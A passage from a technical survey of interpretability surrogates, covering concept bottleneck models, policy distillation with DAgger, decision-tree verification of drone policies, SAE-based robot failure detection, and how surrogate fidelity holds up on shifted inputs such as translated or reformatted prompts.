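Choosing concepts in advance risks missing the ones a network needs. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, take concepts from the network instead. They train an SAE on an image classifier's activations and drop features that are almost never active. GPT-4.1 names each remaining feature from ten images that activate it and ten that don't, and near-identical names are merged. GPT-4.1 then marks each concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images.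 Finally, the researchers train new probes on these marks and a sparse linear classifier on the true labels.

They train new probes because a feature's name is only a guess about what activates it. They therefore use the SAE only to find concepts, and the finished model does not use the SAE's feature values.

To measure how much a reader has to read, they count the concepts needed to cover 95% of a decision, adding up the contributions without their signs. In the worked example with contributions of 2, −0.5 and 0.2, the total is 2.7 and the largest two cover only 93%, so the count is three. With an average count of five, the results were:

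| Task | Original network | Bottleneck | Concepts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 278 |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 73 |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 76.2% | 72.2% | 2,648 |

The average covers all classes, so the count for the class that the model actually predicts may differ.

De Santis and colleagues present such models as possible approximations of the original network, but these figures measure the accuracy of both against the true labels. With accuracies of 76.7% and 73.7% on the birds, the two could agree on anywhere from about 50% to 97% of the images. Training the last classifier on the network's outputs and reporting fidelity would show how good the approximation is.

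They also tested for leakage by replacing the concepts with random words. The real concepts did better when a decision used three to five of them, but at ten or more, the random words did about as well. Even with few concepts, the random words did far better than chance. An earlier method, VLG-CBM, did worse on this test. With random words, it nearly matched the original network using one or two concepts per decision. VLG-CBM checks for each concept only in images of the classes assigned to it, and a concept marked present only in images of one species is practically a label for that species.

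In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) came closer to the original accuracy. They train an SAE on the image embeddings of CLIP, a model that places images and texts in the same vector space. Language models describe the images that most activate each feature, propose concepts and discard those that seem irrelevant or hard to see. The method then approximates each image's embedding with a weighted sum of the concepts' text embeddings and classifies the image from that approximation alone. Its accuracy averaged 86.97% over 11 datasets, against 87.38% for a linear classifier on CLIP's image features.

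However, their search for the number of concepts per image started at 650. The embeddings have only 768 dimensions, so 650 independent directions can rebuild most of almost any embedding, whatever the concepts mean. The top three concepts shown to users may therefore account for little of the decision. In a separate test on three datasets, accuracy nearly leveled off at 300 concepts, and 50 gave reasonable results, so shorter explanations may be possible with some loss of accuracy. Their filter also removes concepts that describe the background, which a surrogate would have to keep if the network relied on them.

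### When to rebuild the model

Rebuilding the model with a concept bottleneck is the better choice when the model isn't in use yet, people know which concepts should matter, and someone will check those concepts case by case. Knee x-rays fit this description well. Radiologists already grade them by bone spurs and joint space, and the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. A doctor can also change the model's grade by correcting a concept, whereas correcting a surrogate's features has no effect on the network.

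In the examples above, adding a bottleneck reduced accuracy by between 0 and 18 percentage points. Concept labels used to be the main expense, but at the prices De Santis and colleagues report, naming and marking 278 bird concepts cost about $44, and the 2,648 for ImageNet about $420. Checking those labels by hand would add to the cost. A bottleneck model also makes different mistakes from the network it replaces, so its developers have to repeat whatever safety and fairness tests that network passed. The step from the input to the concepts remains as opaque as in any other network.

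Rebuilding a network as a concept bottleneck model doesn't explain decisions the original network has already made, just as SARM can't explain an older reward model. A patient who wants to know why last year's system classified a lesion as harmless needs a surrogate for that system.

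## Distilling an agent's policy

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, and policy distillation fits a simpler model, the distilled policy, to choose the same ones. An agent's actions affect what it sees next, unlike a classifier's answer about one image, which has no effect on which image comes next. For example, a robot that turns left enters a different room from one that turns right. A surrogate for an agent therefore has to match a whole chain of decisions.

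### How small disagreements add up

Suppose a surrogate agrees with the network on 98% of the decisions in the network's own runs. If the disagreements are independent, the chance that the surrogate would choose the same action at all 100 steps of a run is

$$0.98^{100}\approx 0.13.$$

Real disagreements often cluster, which greatly changes the share of runs without any. At 98% agreement, a 100-step run has two disagreements on average. If a tenth of the runs contained all of them, with 20 each, the other nine-tenths would have none. A fidelity report for an agent should therefore give this share as well as the agreement per step.

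The 98% describes only the states that the network reaches, so it no longer applies after the first disagreement. For example, suppose a network steers a cart down the middle of a corridor and never strays more than 10 centimeters from the center in its recorded runs. A surrogate fitted to those runs has no data on what the network does at 50 centimeters. One wrong turn by the surrogate can take the cart there, even in the same corridor. The surrogate can then only extrapolate, and a bad extrapolation takes the cart further off course.

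### DAgger

The standard remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, use it in the following form:

1. Run the network in its environment and record each state together with the action the network chose.
2. Fit the surrogate to these pairs.
3. Run the surrogate instead, and for every state it reaches, record the action that the network would have chosen there.
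4. Add the new pairs to the old ones, refit the surrogate to all of them, and return to step 3.

In step 3, the surrogate steers while the network provides the labels. When the surrogate lets the cart drift to 50 centimeters, this adds an example to the data of how the network would steer back. Behavior cloning, an older method, stops after step 2 and so never collects such examples.

DAgger requires an environment where mistakes do little harm, usually a simulator, and a network that the builder can run on any state. A surrogate over learned features automatically meets the second requirement, because computing its features already involves running the network. But the surrogate will reach some states that the network rarely would. The network's activations there may be unusual, and an SAE trained on its normal runs may reconstruct them badly. Adding these activations to the SAE's training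 data would probably help.

A variant called Q-DAgger gives each state $s$ the weight

$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the total future reward the network can expect from that state, and $Q(s,a)$ is the same quantity if it first takes action $a$. A state where the worst action would cost 10 points gets a weight of 10, and one where it would cost 0.1 points gets a weight of 0.1. This makes sense for someone who wants a tree that performs well. For an explanation it has a drawback, because the tree can neglect decisions that barely affect the reward, and a user may want to know about those too.

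### Distilling into several kinds of program

Kohler and colleagues used these methods to distill networks into about 40,000 smaller policies on 16 tasks, including balancing a pole, controlling simulated robots and playing Atari games. They compared linear models, decision trees, oblique trees (which split on weighted sums of variables) and very small neural networks. The smaller policies took quantities such as positions and speeds as inputs, not features from inside the original networks.

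One of the linear policies drives an underpowered car that has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. It computes three scores from the car's position $p$ and velocity $v$ and takes the action with the highest score:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{push left:}&\quad 0.969p-30.830v+0.575\\
\text{coast:}&\quad -0.205p+22.592v-0.63\\
\text{push right:}&\quad -0.763p+8.237v+0.054
\end{aligned}$$

At the bottom of the valley, where $p$ is about −0.5, the car pushes left if its velocity is below about −0.009 and right if it is between −0.009 and 0.067. Above that, close to its top speed of 0.07, it coasts. So it mostly pushes in the direction it is already moving, which a reader can work out with a calculator.

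Kohler and colleagues compared how easy the policies are to follow by rewriting each one as plain Python code and measuring its running time per decision and its size in bytes. Trees were fast because each decision follows only one path. But a small neural network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

DAgger produced policies with higher rewards than behavior cloning in both groups of tasks where the two were compared. The distilled policies almost always matched the original networks on the simple control tasks, but on average they fell short on the robot tasks and Atari games. Among the kinds of program tested, small neural networks tended to do best on the control tasks and trees on the Atari games, but none solved the game Seaquest, which has 180 input variables.

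### Equal reward does not mean equal decisions

The benchmark scores policies by reward, not by fidelity, which is how often they choose the network's action. Suppose a network crosses a 10-by-10 grid from the bottom left to the top right by moving right to the edge and then up. A surrogate that moves up and then right also takes 18 steps and earns the same reward. But on the network's route the two agree only on the nine upward moves, so the surrogate's fidelity is 50%.

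A surrogate can score higher than the network it imitates. If it does so reliably, it must choose different actions from the network in some situations. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) distilled networks into trees that can split on the difference between two variables, such as a player's current and previous position. Trees with as few as 16 nodes outscored the original networks on simple control tasks and on some Atari games, including Pong.

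High action agreement doesn't guarantee equal reward. Suppose a robot arm needs 100 steps to pick up a cup and closes its gripper at only one of them. A surrogate that makes every movement correctly but never closes the gripper agrees with the network 99% of the time and never picks up the cup. Reward is therefore worth reporting alongside agreement, and agreement is worth measuring separately on the states that the network reaches and those that the surrogate reaches.

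### A tree with 1,800 tests

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) distilled the policies of a team of simulated drones into decision trees. In the main experiment, five drones move around a grid, exchange coded messages and try to capture three targets within 200 steps. For each drone, Farooq and Iqbal fitted a tree to 100,000 recorded decisions. On 20,000 held-out cases, the trees matched the networks 97.9% of the time. This match rate depended heavily on 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target. With only the drones' 14 raw observations as inputs, it was 78.2%.

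Each tree has a depth of 15 and about 1,800 internal nodes, each of which is a test. Limiting the depth to 10 reduced fidelity to 91.2%, while a depth of 20 more than doubled the number of tests and raised fidelity only to 98.3%. Nobody can take in 1,800 tests, so the tree doesn't explain the policy as a whole. Farooq and Iqbal list the features that the trees test most often. The most common is the distance to the nearest target, which accounts for 18% of the tests. But these counts can mislead, because a test near the top of a tree affects far more decisions than one near the bottom.

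The tree can still explain single decisions, since each one takes at most 15 tests. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Xi-Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025) distilled agents into trees with DAgger, then gave a language model the tests that led to a decision and had it explain the action in prose. In a simulated rescue task, for example, the tests that led to an engineer's action might check only whether rooms are unexplored, not whether there is rubble to clear, which suggests that the engineer is exploring.

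For exploring agents with a long-term goal, a human expert judged that the path-based explanations identified the agent's strategy in 90% of 20 cases, compared with 40% for explanations based on recorded states and actions. But the path-based explanations identified the specific goal in only 25% of cases. The agents in these tests followed hand-written rules, so the researchers could compare the explanations with the true reasons. For a neural network, a decision path that doesn't mention rubble shows only that the tree didn't need to test for it, and the network may still take rubble into account.

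### What the tree can verify

Software can check a tree that is too large for people to read. Kohler and colleagues give an example in their benchmark, for a policy that lands a spacecraft. A program searches for any state close to the ground in which the policy would push the craft downward. If there is none, the policy is safe in this respect in every state that close to the ground, including those that no test run would have reached.

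Farooq and Iqbal converted their trees into a probabilistic model of the drones and used a program called PRISM to calculate how likely various events were. The model met all five safety requirements. For example, the probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. The model failed two of the 13 other requirements, including one that the drones have at least a 50% chance of capturing all three targets. Their chance was 43.8%.

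These results are about the model, which differs even from the trees. It sometimes replaces a tree's action with a random one, to represent the tree's errors, and it estimates how neighboring drones behave from recorded runs. To connect the results to the networks, Farooq and Iqbal give the bound

$$p_{\text{network}}\le p_{\text{tree}}+H\varepsilon,$$

where each $p$ is the probability of the unwanted event, $H$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ is the disagreement rate. The idea is that a run can end differently only if it contains a disagreement, and at most a share $H\varepsilon$ of runs do. With 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 2.1%, the bound is 4.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

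The bound on collisions would stay below 1% only if the disagreement rate were under 0.0035%, or about one decision in 29,000. A test on 20,000 cases couldn't establish a rate that low, even if the tree got every case right.

Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes. The collision rate was 0.2%, close to the model's 0.3%. The match was worse for capturing all the targets, at 48.2% for the networks and 43.8% for the model. Where the disagreements occurred helps explain this difference. Only 7% occurred when another drone was close enough to risk a collision, while 68% occurred in crowded areas where a drone was in contact with at least three others.

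The simulation gives more direct evidence of the networks' collision rate than the model does. The tree is more useful for finding dangerous states that random runs would miss, because a builder can then run the network on each of those states to confirm whether it makes the same dangerous choice. A proof that the tree is safe doesn't show that the network is safe.

### Surrogates over an agent's internal features

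The trees above use quantities that people defined in advance. For their sorting-game agent, Tan and colleagues instead used features from the agent's own activations, with a single loss for the SAE and the linear readout $G$:

$$\mathcal L=\|h-\hat h\|_2^2+\beta\|z\|_1+\alpha\|G(z)-\ell\|_2^2.$$

The first two terms come from an ordinary SAE, and $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are constant weights. The third trains the readout to predict $\ell$, the agent's scores for its possible actions. Because this term also trains the encoder, it favors features whose weighted sum predicts $\ell$ well. That should improve fidelity, but it also makes a good fit weaker evidence that the agent itself combines such features linearly.

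Tan and colleagues focused on what the features represent rather than on how well the readout matches the agent. For each of the four buckets, they collected the features that were at least 80% precise, meaning that the agent chose that bucket at least 80% of the time when the feature was active. Whenever the agent chose a bucket, at least one of that bucket's features was active. But a rule that predicts a bucket whenever any of its features is active would be right only 51% of the time on average, because each feature adds its own false alarms.

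Features like these may also do little more than restate the action. In one episode, the agent put a triangle into bucket 2, the game rejected the move, and the agent put a triangle into bucket 3. The active features changed from "triangle" and "bucket 2" to "triangle" and "bucket 3". A surrogate over these features could predict both moves without explaining why the rejection made the agent switch. To explain the switch, it would need a feature for the rejection or for the rule the agent currently assumes.

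Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, separate features for states, such as "bowl grasped", from features for decisions, such as "gripper closing next". They trained SAEs on three models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They accepted a feature's name only if it was correct at least 90% of the time the feature was active in new runs. When a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the robot misjudged the bowl's position or closed too early. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, Ahmed and colleagues diagnose an early decision to close.

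To test whether the models use their decision features, Ahmed and colleagues held one feature at a high value while a simulated robot moved. For 12 of 14 movement features in a model called OpenVLA, the robot then moved in the named direction on at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%. In another model, $\pi_{0.5}$, the effect was reversed. Holding the positive-$x$ movement feature high cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, whereas holding random features high gave 48%. They attribute this to how $\pi_{0.5}$ encodes its decisions. A linear surrogate fitted to ordinary runs would probably give this feature a positive weight and predict the robot's movements well, but it would get the direction of the intervention's effect wrong.

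They also fitted a weighted sum of feature activity over time to warn of failures. It predicts whether the robot will fail at its task, not which action it will take, so it is not a surrogate for the policy. For $\pi_{0.5}$ in simulation, the warning had an AUC of 0.991 and half as many false alarms as one based on the full activations, which had an AUC of 0.988. On a physical robot, where operators stopped failing attempts early, the same kind of warning could not be distinguished from chance. Explaining the failures was harder than detecting them. A language model that diagnosed failures from the named features identified the right type in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases.

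A warning is of little use if the robot can no longer recover. To estimate when recovery becomes unlikely, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, restored saved moments from failed simulator runs and let OpenVLA continue from each. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which OpenVLA's estimated chance of success stayed at 10% or less. A logistic regression on SAE features with a strict threshold gave a warning before that point in 33% of failures and false alarms in 14% of successful runs. A looser threshold raised these figures to 88% and 64%.

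Some of this predictive power may come from recognizing the task, since OpenVLA succeeded in 12% of attempts at one task and 80% at another. Rogers and colleagues compared their predictor with always guessing the more common outcome at each time step, but ruling out this explanation would require a baseline that predicts from the task alone.

Restoring saved states would also help judge a distilled policy. A builder can return to a state where the surrogate and the network disagree, take the surrogate's action once, and let the network finish the run. If the outcome rarely changes, the disagreement probably doesn't matter for the reward.

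### Surrogates for language-model agents

When several agents interact, each one's actions also change what the others observe. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed 17 simulated agents on a circle, all controlled by the language model GPT-5.4 mini. At each step, every agent receives a description of the others' positions relative to its own, then moves forward, moves back or stays put. A run of 100 steps takes 1,700 calls to the model, so they tried to replace the model with surrogates that predict the probability of each action.

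They fitted one surrogate for each of three ways of describing the positions: a summary in six numbers and two histograms with differently labeled bins. They chose the surrogates' inputs by hand. All three received 15 numbers about how the other agents are spread around the circle, and the two histogram surrogates also received the share of agents in each of 24 sections. None used the model's activations, so these are not surrogates over learned features, but the tests would suit any surrogate for an agent:

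1. Does the surrogate still predict the model when the researchers measure the same situations again?
2. Does it predict controlled situations that they left out of the fitting?
3. Do the situations that arise in real runs resemble the fitting data, and did the model respond consistently to similar situations there?
4. Does it predict new runs when it takes the model's place?

All three surrogates passed the second test, but both histogram surrogates failed the third. For one of them, every situation from the runs had an exact match in the fitting data, but the model's responses to similar situations varied so much that only about 5% of the situations with 16 other agents had adequate support. Ezaki and colleagues could not determine whether the variation came from random noise, a change in the model over time, or inputs that omit something the model responds to.

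The surrogate for the six-number summary had a more specific fault. When the other agents form two equal groups on opposite sides of the circle, the model mostly stays put, and the surrogate had learned this correctly from the controlled situations. But a split of 52 to 48 is uneven enough to make the model move again. On a set of situations from real runs in which the model always moved, the surrogate gave staying put an average probability of 13%. Its results on the controlled situations had not revealed this error.

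Ezaki and colleagues added a separate predictor for almost perfectly balanced groups, then froze the new version and compared it with 44 new runs of the language model. On average, it predicted how often the agents moved and how closely they ended up aligned better than the old one, though not every measure improved. The repair resembles a round of DAgger, except that the situations that exposed the error came from the language model's runs rather than the surrogate's.

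## Predicting behavior on unfamiliar inputs

A fidelity score covers inputs that the network has already been run on, where people can check what it did. An explanation is most useful for untried inputs, such as next year's loan applications or a jailbreak that nobody has written yet, but those are also the inputs for which there is least evidence that the explanation holds. Anthropic's researchers raised this problem in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared in 2024. They hoped that interpretability could become a "test set for safety" and show whether a model that seems safe in training will be safe in use. For that, the analysis must hold off-distribution, on inputs unlike those it was based on.

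In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a model that translates English into Spanish. In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine "el", and the neuron could mean either "doctor" or "male". Both readings fit the familiar sentences, which is the non-identifiability problem again, so telling them apart takes an unfamiliar one, such as a sentence about a female doctor. Lee and colleagues argue that interpretations should make predictions about such inputs. They rate SAEs and probes as "maybe" meeting that standard, and concept bottleneck models and attention patterns as failing it.

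### How a good surrogate can fail on new inputs

The surrogate for the simplified news classifier outputs Sport when "sports vocabulary − agency mark − 0.5" is positive. It matches the network on all hundred familiar articles but could fail on new ones for three reasons.

**A feature can change its meaning on unfamiliar inputs.** The sports feature might not be active on Serbian articles, as Karne found for many features with English labels. The network could still recognize a match report through other features, but the surrogate would predict World. Lee and colleagues cite a similar case, in which a refusal feature identified on chat-formatted text did not carry over to ordinary web text. Probes have the same problem when their training images don't resemble the task's images.

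**The readout can fail even when the features keep their meaning.** Suppose that the sports feature takes values up to 1 in the familiar articles but reaches 5 in a long match report with an agency mark. The weighted sum is then 5 − 1 − 0.5 = 3.5, so the surrogate predicts Sport. If the network classifies every article with an agency mark as World, the surrogate is wrong because its weights were accurate only for the familiar range of values.

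A surrogate can mispredict the network's behavior on unfamiliar inputs if it leaves out a feature the network uses. For example, the network might classify every article that mentions a president as World. If none of the familiar sport reports mentioned a president, the surrogate could match the network on them without that feature. But the network would classify a report of a president opening the Olympic Games as World, while the surrogate would predict Sport.

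A surrogate for an agent can cause the shift itself, because its mistakes lead it into unfamiliar states. But fidelity doesn't always fall on unfamiliar inputs. Eshbaugh's linear surrogate for a house-price network matched the network about as well in the richest areas, which were missing from the network's training data, as in other areas.

### Simplified transformers on bracket languages

To study such failures, researchers need to know exactly what is new about an input. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, therefore used strings of balanced brackets, such as "([]{})". They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. Each transformer had two layers with one attention head each. The test was to predict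 closing brackets whose partners were at least ten positions back. They prepared these test sets, among others, in advance:

| Test set | What is new | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structure | Only the types of bracket | 100% |
| Unseen structure | The order of opening and closing brackets | Nearly 100% |
| Unseen depth | Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% |

To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The head in the second layer is mostly responsible for this. It compares a vector for the current position, called the query, with a vector for each earlier position, called a key, and attends most to the position whose key best matches the query. These vectors appeared to encode nesting depth, so that the head matches a closing bracket with an opening bracket at the same depth.

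Friedman and colleagues simplified this head in three ways and left the rest of the network running:

- Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions in which the queries and keys vary most. They kept only the top few directions.
- Clustering sorts the vectors into groups. They replaced each vector with the center of its group.
- One-hot attention puts all of the head's attention on the best match instead of spreading it over several positions.

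They fitted the SVD and the clusters to 1,000 training strings. One-hot attention doesn't depend on any data.

With four of the 32 dimensions, the SVD version made the same prediction as the original network on nearly 100% of strings with a seen structure. On unseen structures, the original network was almost always right, but the simplified version often differed from it. Clustering produced a similar gap. Someone who trusted either simplification would have underestimated how accurate the network is on unseen structures.

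One-hot attention matched the network well on new structures, but it erred in the opposite direction at unseen depths, where it was slightly more accurate than the network. A simplification can therefore match a network on one kind of unfamiliar input but not another, and it can make the network look more reliable than it is.

The errors suggest that the SVD version failed because its simplified vectors blurred each bracket's exact depth. The vectors still recorded whether the depth was odd or even, but the head could confuse depth 4 with depth 2. This probably did little harm on short strings, which contain few wrong candidates. At depths 11 and 12, a version with eight dimensions did poorly where the original network often succeeded.

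Not all of the gap comes from a change in distribution. The strings with seen structures had at most 30 brackets, far fewer than many training strings. On a fresh sample from the training distribution, Friedman and colleagues got nearly the same results as on long strings with unseen structures. Measuring fidelity on short, easy cases can therefore overestimate it even for ordinary new inputs.

They then studied four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character in Java functions with at most three levels of nested brackets. They simplified one attention head at a time with SVD and compared the simplified and original networks only on characters that the original predicted correctly. The two networks agreed more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. Agreement was not clearly lower on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code contains other clues about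 which bracket comes next.

The gap was largest for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. For these repeated names, simplifying one head to 16 dimensions reduced agreement to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. That head seems to copy earlier text, which requires attending to exactly the right place. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, which a network can often predict from the characters just before them.

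These percentages don't apply to surrogates, because Friedman and colleagues simplified the network's internal representations and didn't fit a readout to its outputs. But one of their explanations also applies to a surrogate fitted with a lasso. A method fitted to a sample keeps what varies most in that sample and drops features that vary little there, even though those features may matter a great deal elsewhere.

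A rule list can also overestimate the network's accuracy, as one-hot attention does. It could state the bracket rule exactly and match the network on every familiar string. On the deeper strings, the rule list would always be right, but it would agree with the network only about 75% of the time because the network gets the rest wrong.

### Classifiers that agree until the data changes

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of a single type of bracket as true or false. Two rules fitted the training data equally well, because every training string satisfied both or neither. One rule accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets. The other also requires correct nesting, so it rejects "())(". Every classifier reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar data.

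Li and colleagues then tested the 270 classifiers on strings with equal counts but incorrect nesting. Sixty-six classifiers accepted all of these strings, as the counting rule does, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them. A surrogate that applies the counting rule would have at least 99% fidelity to every classifier on familiar strings. On the new strings, it would always agree with those 66 classifiers and never with the three that rejected every string.

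On the new strings, eighteen classifiers answered true if the first bracket was an opening one and false otherwise. They can't have used this rule on familiar data, because it gets half of the false strings there wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from an early stage of training and that the network suppresses it only on familiar inputs. If so, nothing in the network's outputs on familiar inputs would lead a surrogate fitted to them to include the rule.

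They next asked whether a classifier's internal behavior on familiar strings predicts which rule it will follow on new ones. They looked for attention heads that track violations, which are positions where the string up to that point has more closing brackets than opening ones. Among the 180 classifiers with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings, but only 68% of those that rejected most of the new strings had such a head.

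To test prediction properly, Li and colleagues held some classifiers out. The table gives the AUC for predicting whether a held-out classifier belonged to the group that follows the nesting rule:

| Predictor | Random held-out classifiers | Held-out training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Has a head that tracks violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

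The training settings, such as the number of layers, were the best predictor when other classifiers had the same settings. For a new combination of settings, they were little better than chance, but the attention patterns still helped. An attention pattern also predicted which rule each of 79 language models used to turn statements into questions, with an AUC of 0.76. These predictions require many similar networks whose behavior on new inputs is already known. Someone with only a single large network would have to hope that findings from smaller networks apply to it.

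The heads were much worse at explaining how the classifiers work. Li and colleagues made every head spread its attention evenly, which removes the patterns. As expected, this weakened the nesting rule in classifiers with one type of violation-tracking head. But it strengthened the rule in classifiers with another, equally predictive type, so those heads had been weakening the behavior they predicted. A surrogate can therefore succeed on unfamiliar data without being faithful.

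Evening out the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new ones. The correlation between the two effects across classifiers was 0.24. Intervention tests on familiar inputs may therefore be a poor guide to which features matter on new ones, and a surrogate's builder should repeat the tests on the new inputs.

### What SAE features lose under shift

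Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected SAE features to do well on unfamiliar data, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than one that uses every activation. In work published in March 2025, they tested this by training probes on Gemma 2 9B, a chat model, to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The training prompts included four jailbreaks. The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from other datasets and used two new jailbreaks, as well as new instructions that make a harmful-looking prompt harmless, such as a request to repeat it in capitals.

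An ordinary linear probe on the activations had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on shifted ones. Probes on about 20 SAE features were also almost perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on shifted ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the loss comes from information that the SAE discards, which was almost irrelevant to the familiar task but mattered much more on the new one. They compared a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations with one trained on the activations themselves. The probe on the reconstruction scored 0.0018 lower on familiar test prompts and 0.048 lower, about 27 times as much, on shifted prompts.

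Smith and colleagues could not determine the full cause. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features, or the SAE may have learned the relevant features badly. Some features may also represent accidental patterns, so limiting a probe to a few features would not stop it from relying on those patterns. The probes learned to predict human labels for the prompts, so these results don't measure fidelity to the network's own decisions. But a surrogate that predicts refusals from the same features would lose the same information.

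*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a geometric reason for such losses. An SAE learns decoder directions that suit its training activations, but new inputs can produce activations that vary in other directions. For example, if the training activations all lie along (1, 0), the SAE learns only that direction. It then reconstructs a new activation of (0.87, 0.5) as (0.87, 0). If the network's logit is the second coordinate, the surrogate receives none of the information it needs to predict the logit.

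They measure the mismatch as

$$\Delta = \|\Pi_{\text{new}}-\Pi_{\text{dec}}\|_F,$$

where $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ projects onto the main directions of the new activations, $\Pi_{\text{dec}}$ projects onto the main decoder directions, and the bars denote the overall size of the difference between the two matrices. In a small artificial network, both $\Delta$ and the reconstruction error grew steadily as they increased the shift.

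Their remedy rotates the decoder directions toward the new activations and then refits them, using about 2,000 unlabeled activations and a few seconds of computing. They measured how much a model's loss changed when the model ran on the SAE's reconstruction of prompts designed to induce false statements. The remedy cut this change from 0.041 to 0.002 for GPT-2 small, but only from 0.065 to 0.060 for the much larger Llama-3.1-8B.

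Realignment can't improve a surrogate with fitted weights. It leaves the encoder unchanged, so every feature keeps its value and the surrogate makes the same predictions. It changes only what depends on the decoder, such as calculated weights and the effects of interventions. A small $\Delta$ doesn't guarantee that interventions will have stronger effects. In one test on GPT-2, the rotation alone reduced the mismatch to zero, but removing the most important features then changed the output less than before.

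Other results are more encouraging. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) found that SAE reconstructions preserved most of two models' ability to predict Wikipedia text, which was unlike the SAEs' training mix. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, an SAE trained only on text had features that also responded to images, although Anthropic's researchers warned against inferring too much from this. These findings are compatible with those of Smith and colleagues, because a reconstruction can lose the information needed for one decision while barely changing the model's average loss on text.

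### A frozen readout on altered prompts

Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a more direct test by fitting linear readouts over SAE features from Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B to classify prompts as harmful or harmless. They then froze the readouts and altered the test prompts without changing the underlying requests. They added irrelevant sentences, wrapped the prompts in a new format, or made small edits to words and punctuation.

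The AUC stayed above 0.90 for every kind of alteration, but 4.2% to 9.5% of the decisions changed. Both can happen because the AUC depends only on how the readout ranks prompts, while a decision depends on a fixed threshold. If an alteration raised every score by 0.3, the AUC would stay the same, but the decision would change for every prompt that had scored less than 0.3 below the threshold. Prompts whose original scores were close to the threshold were the most likely to be misclassified after an alteration.

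The change in a linear readout is the sum of each feature's weight times the change in its value, so each feature's contribution can be calculated exactly. The two full readouts had 415 and 862 nonzero weights. For each prompt, Mei and Ma picked about 20 features whose values changed strongly and consistently across a few altered versions of the prompt. In other altered versions, these features accounted for about 58% and 63% of the variation in the readouts' changes. Resetting them to their original values corrected 72% of the errors.

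These readouts also learned from human labels. When a surrogate's decision changes, that is a mistake only if the network's answer stays the same, and language models do sometimes respond differently to a reformatted prompt. A builder should therefore compare the change in the surrogate's output with the change in the network's logit. No published study appears to fit a readout over SAE features to a network's outputs and then make this comparison on shifted inputs.

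### How to test a surrogate on shifted inputs

The test itself is fairly simple, provided the builder makes the main decisions before seeing any results:

1. Choose the shift and collect the inputs before fitting anything.
2. Fit the surrogate on familiar inputs only. This includes choosing the features, the penalty and any thresholds.
3. State what the network would do on each shifted input if it kept to its familiar pattern.
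4. Run the network and the surrogate on the shifted inputs. Score the cases where the network departs from the familiar pattern separately from the rest.

If the builder chose the shift afterwards, they could keep trying shifts until the surrogate passed one. The best choice is usually a change that people expect in use, such as a new language or a new group of customers. The surrogate's features can suggest others. Smith and colleagues found that a question-mark feature in their SAE separated harmless prompts from harmful ones, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed such formatting differences from their data, but someone explaining a finished classifier could test it on harmful questions instead. Testing one shift is rarely enough. One-hot attention, for example, passed on new structures but failed at new depths.

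The familiar pattern in step 3 is easiest to define with paired inputs. If the shift is a new language, each translated prompt has an English original, and the network departs from its pattern when it answers the two differently. Without pairs, the builder can fit a simple reference model, such as a list of keywords, to the network's outputs on familiar inputs, then count a departure wherever the network's output differs from the reference model's. The surrogate can't serve as the reference, because it would then be wrong on every departure by definition.

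For example, suppose that a surrogate predicts whether a chatbot will refuse a prompt, and the shift consists of 200 prompts translated from English. The chatbot treats 160 of them like the English originals and the other 40 differently. The surrogate agrees with the chatbot on 164 of the 200, or 82%:

| Cases | Number | Surrogate agrees | "Same as in English" agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot keeps to its pattern | 160 | 158 (99%) | 160 (100%) |
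| Chatbot departs from it | 40 | 6 (15%) | 0 (0%) |
| All | 200 | 164 (82%) | 160 (80%) |

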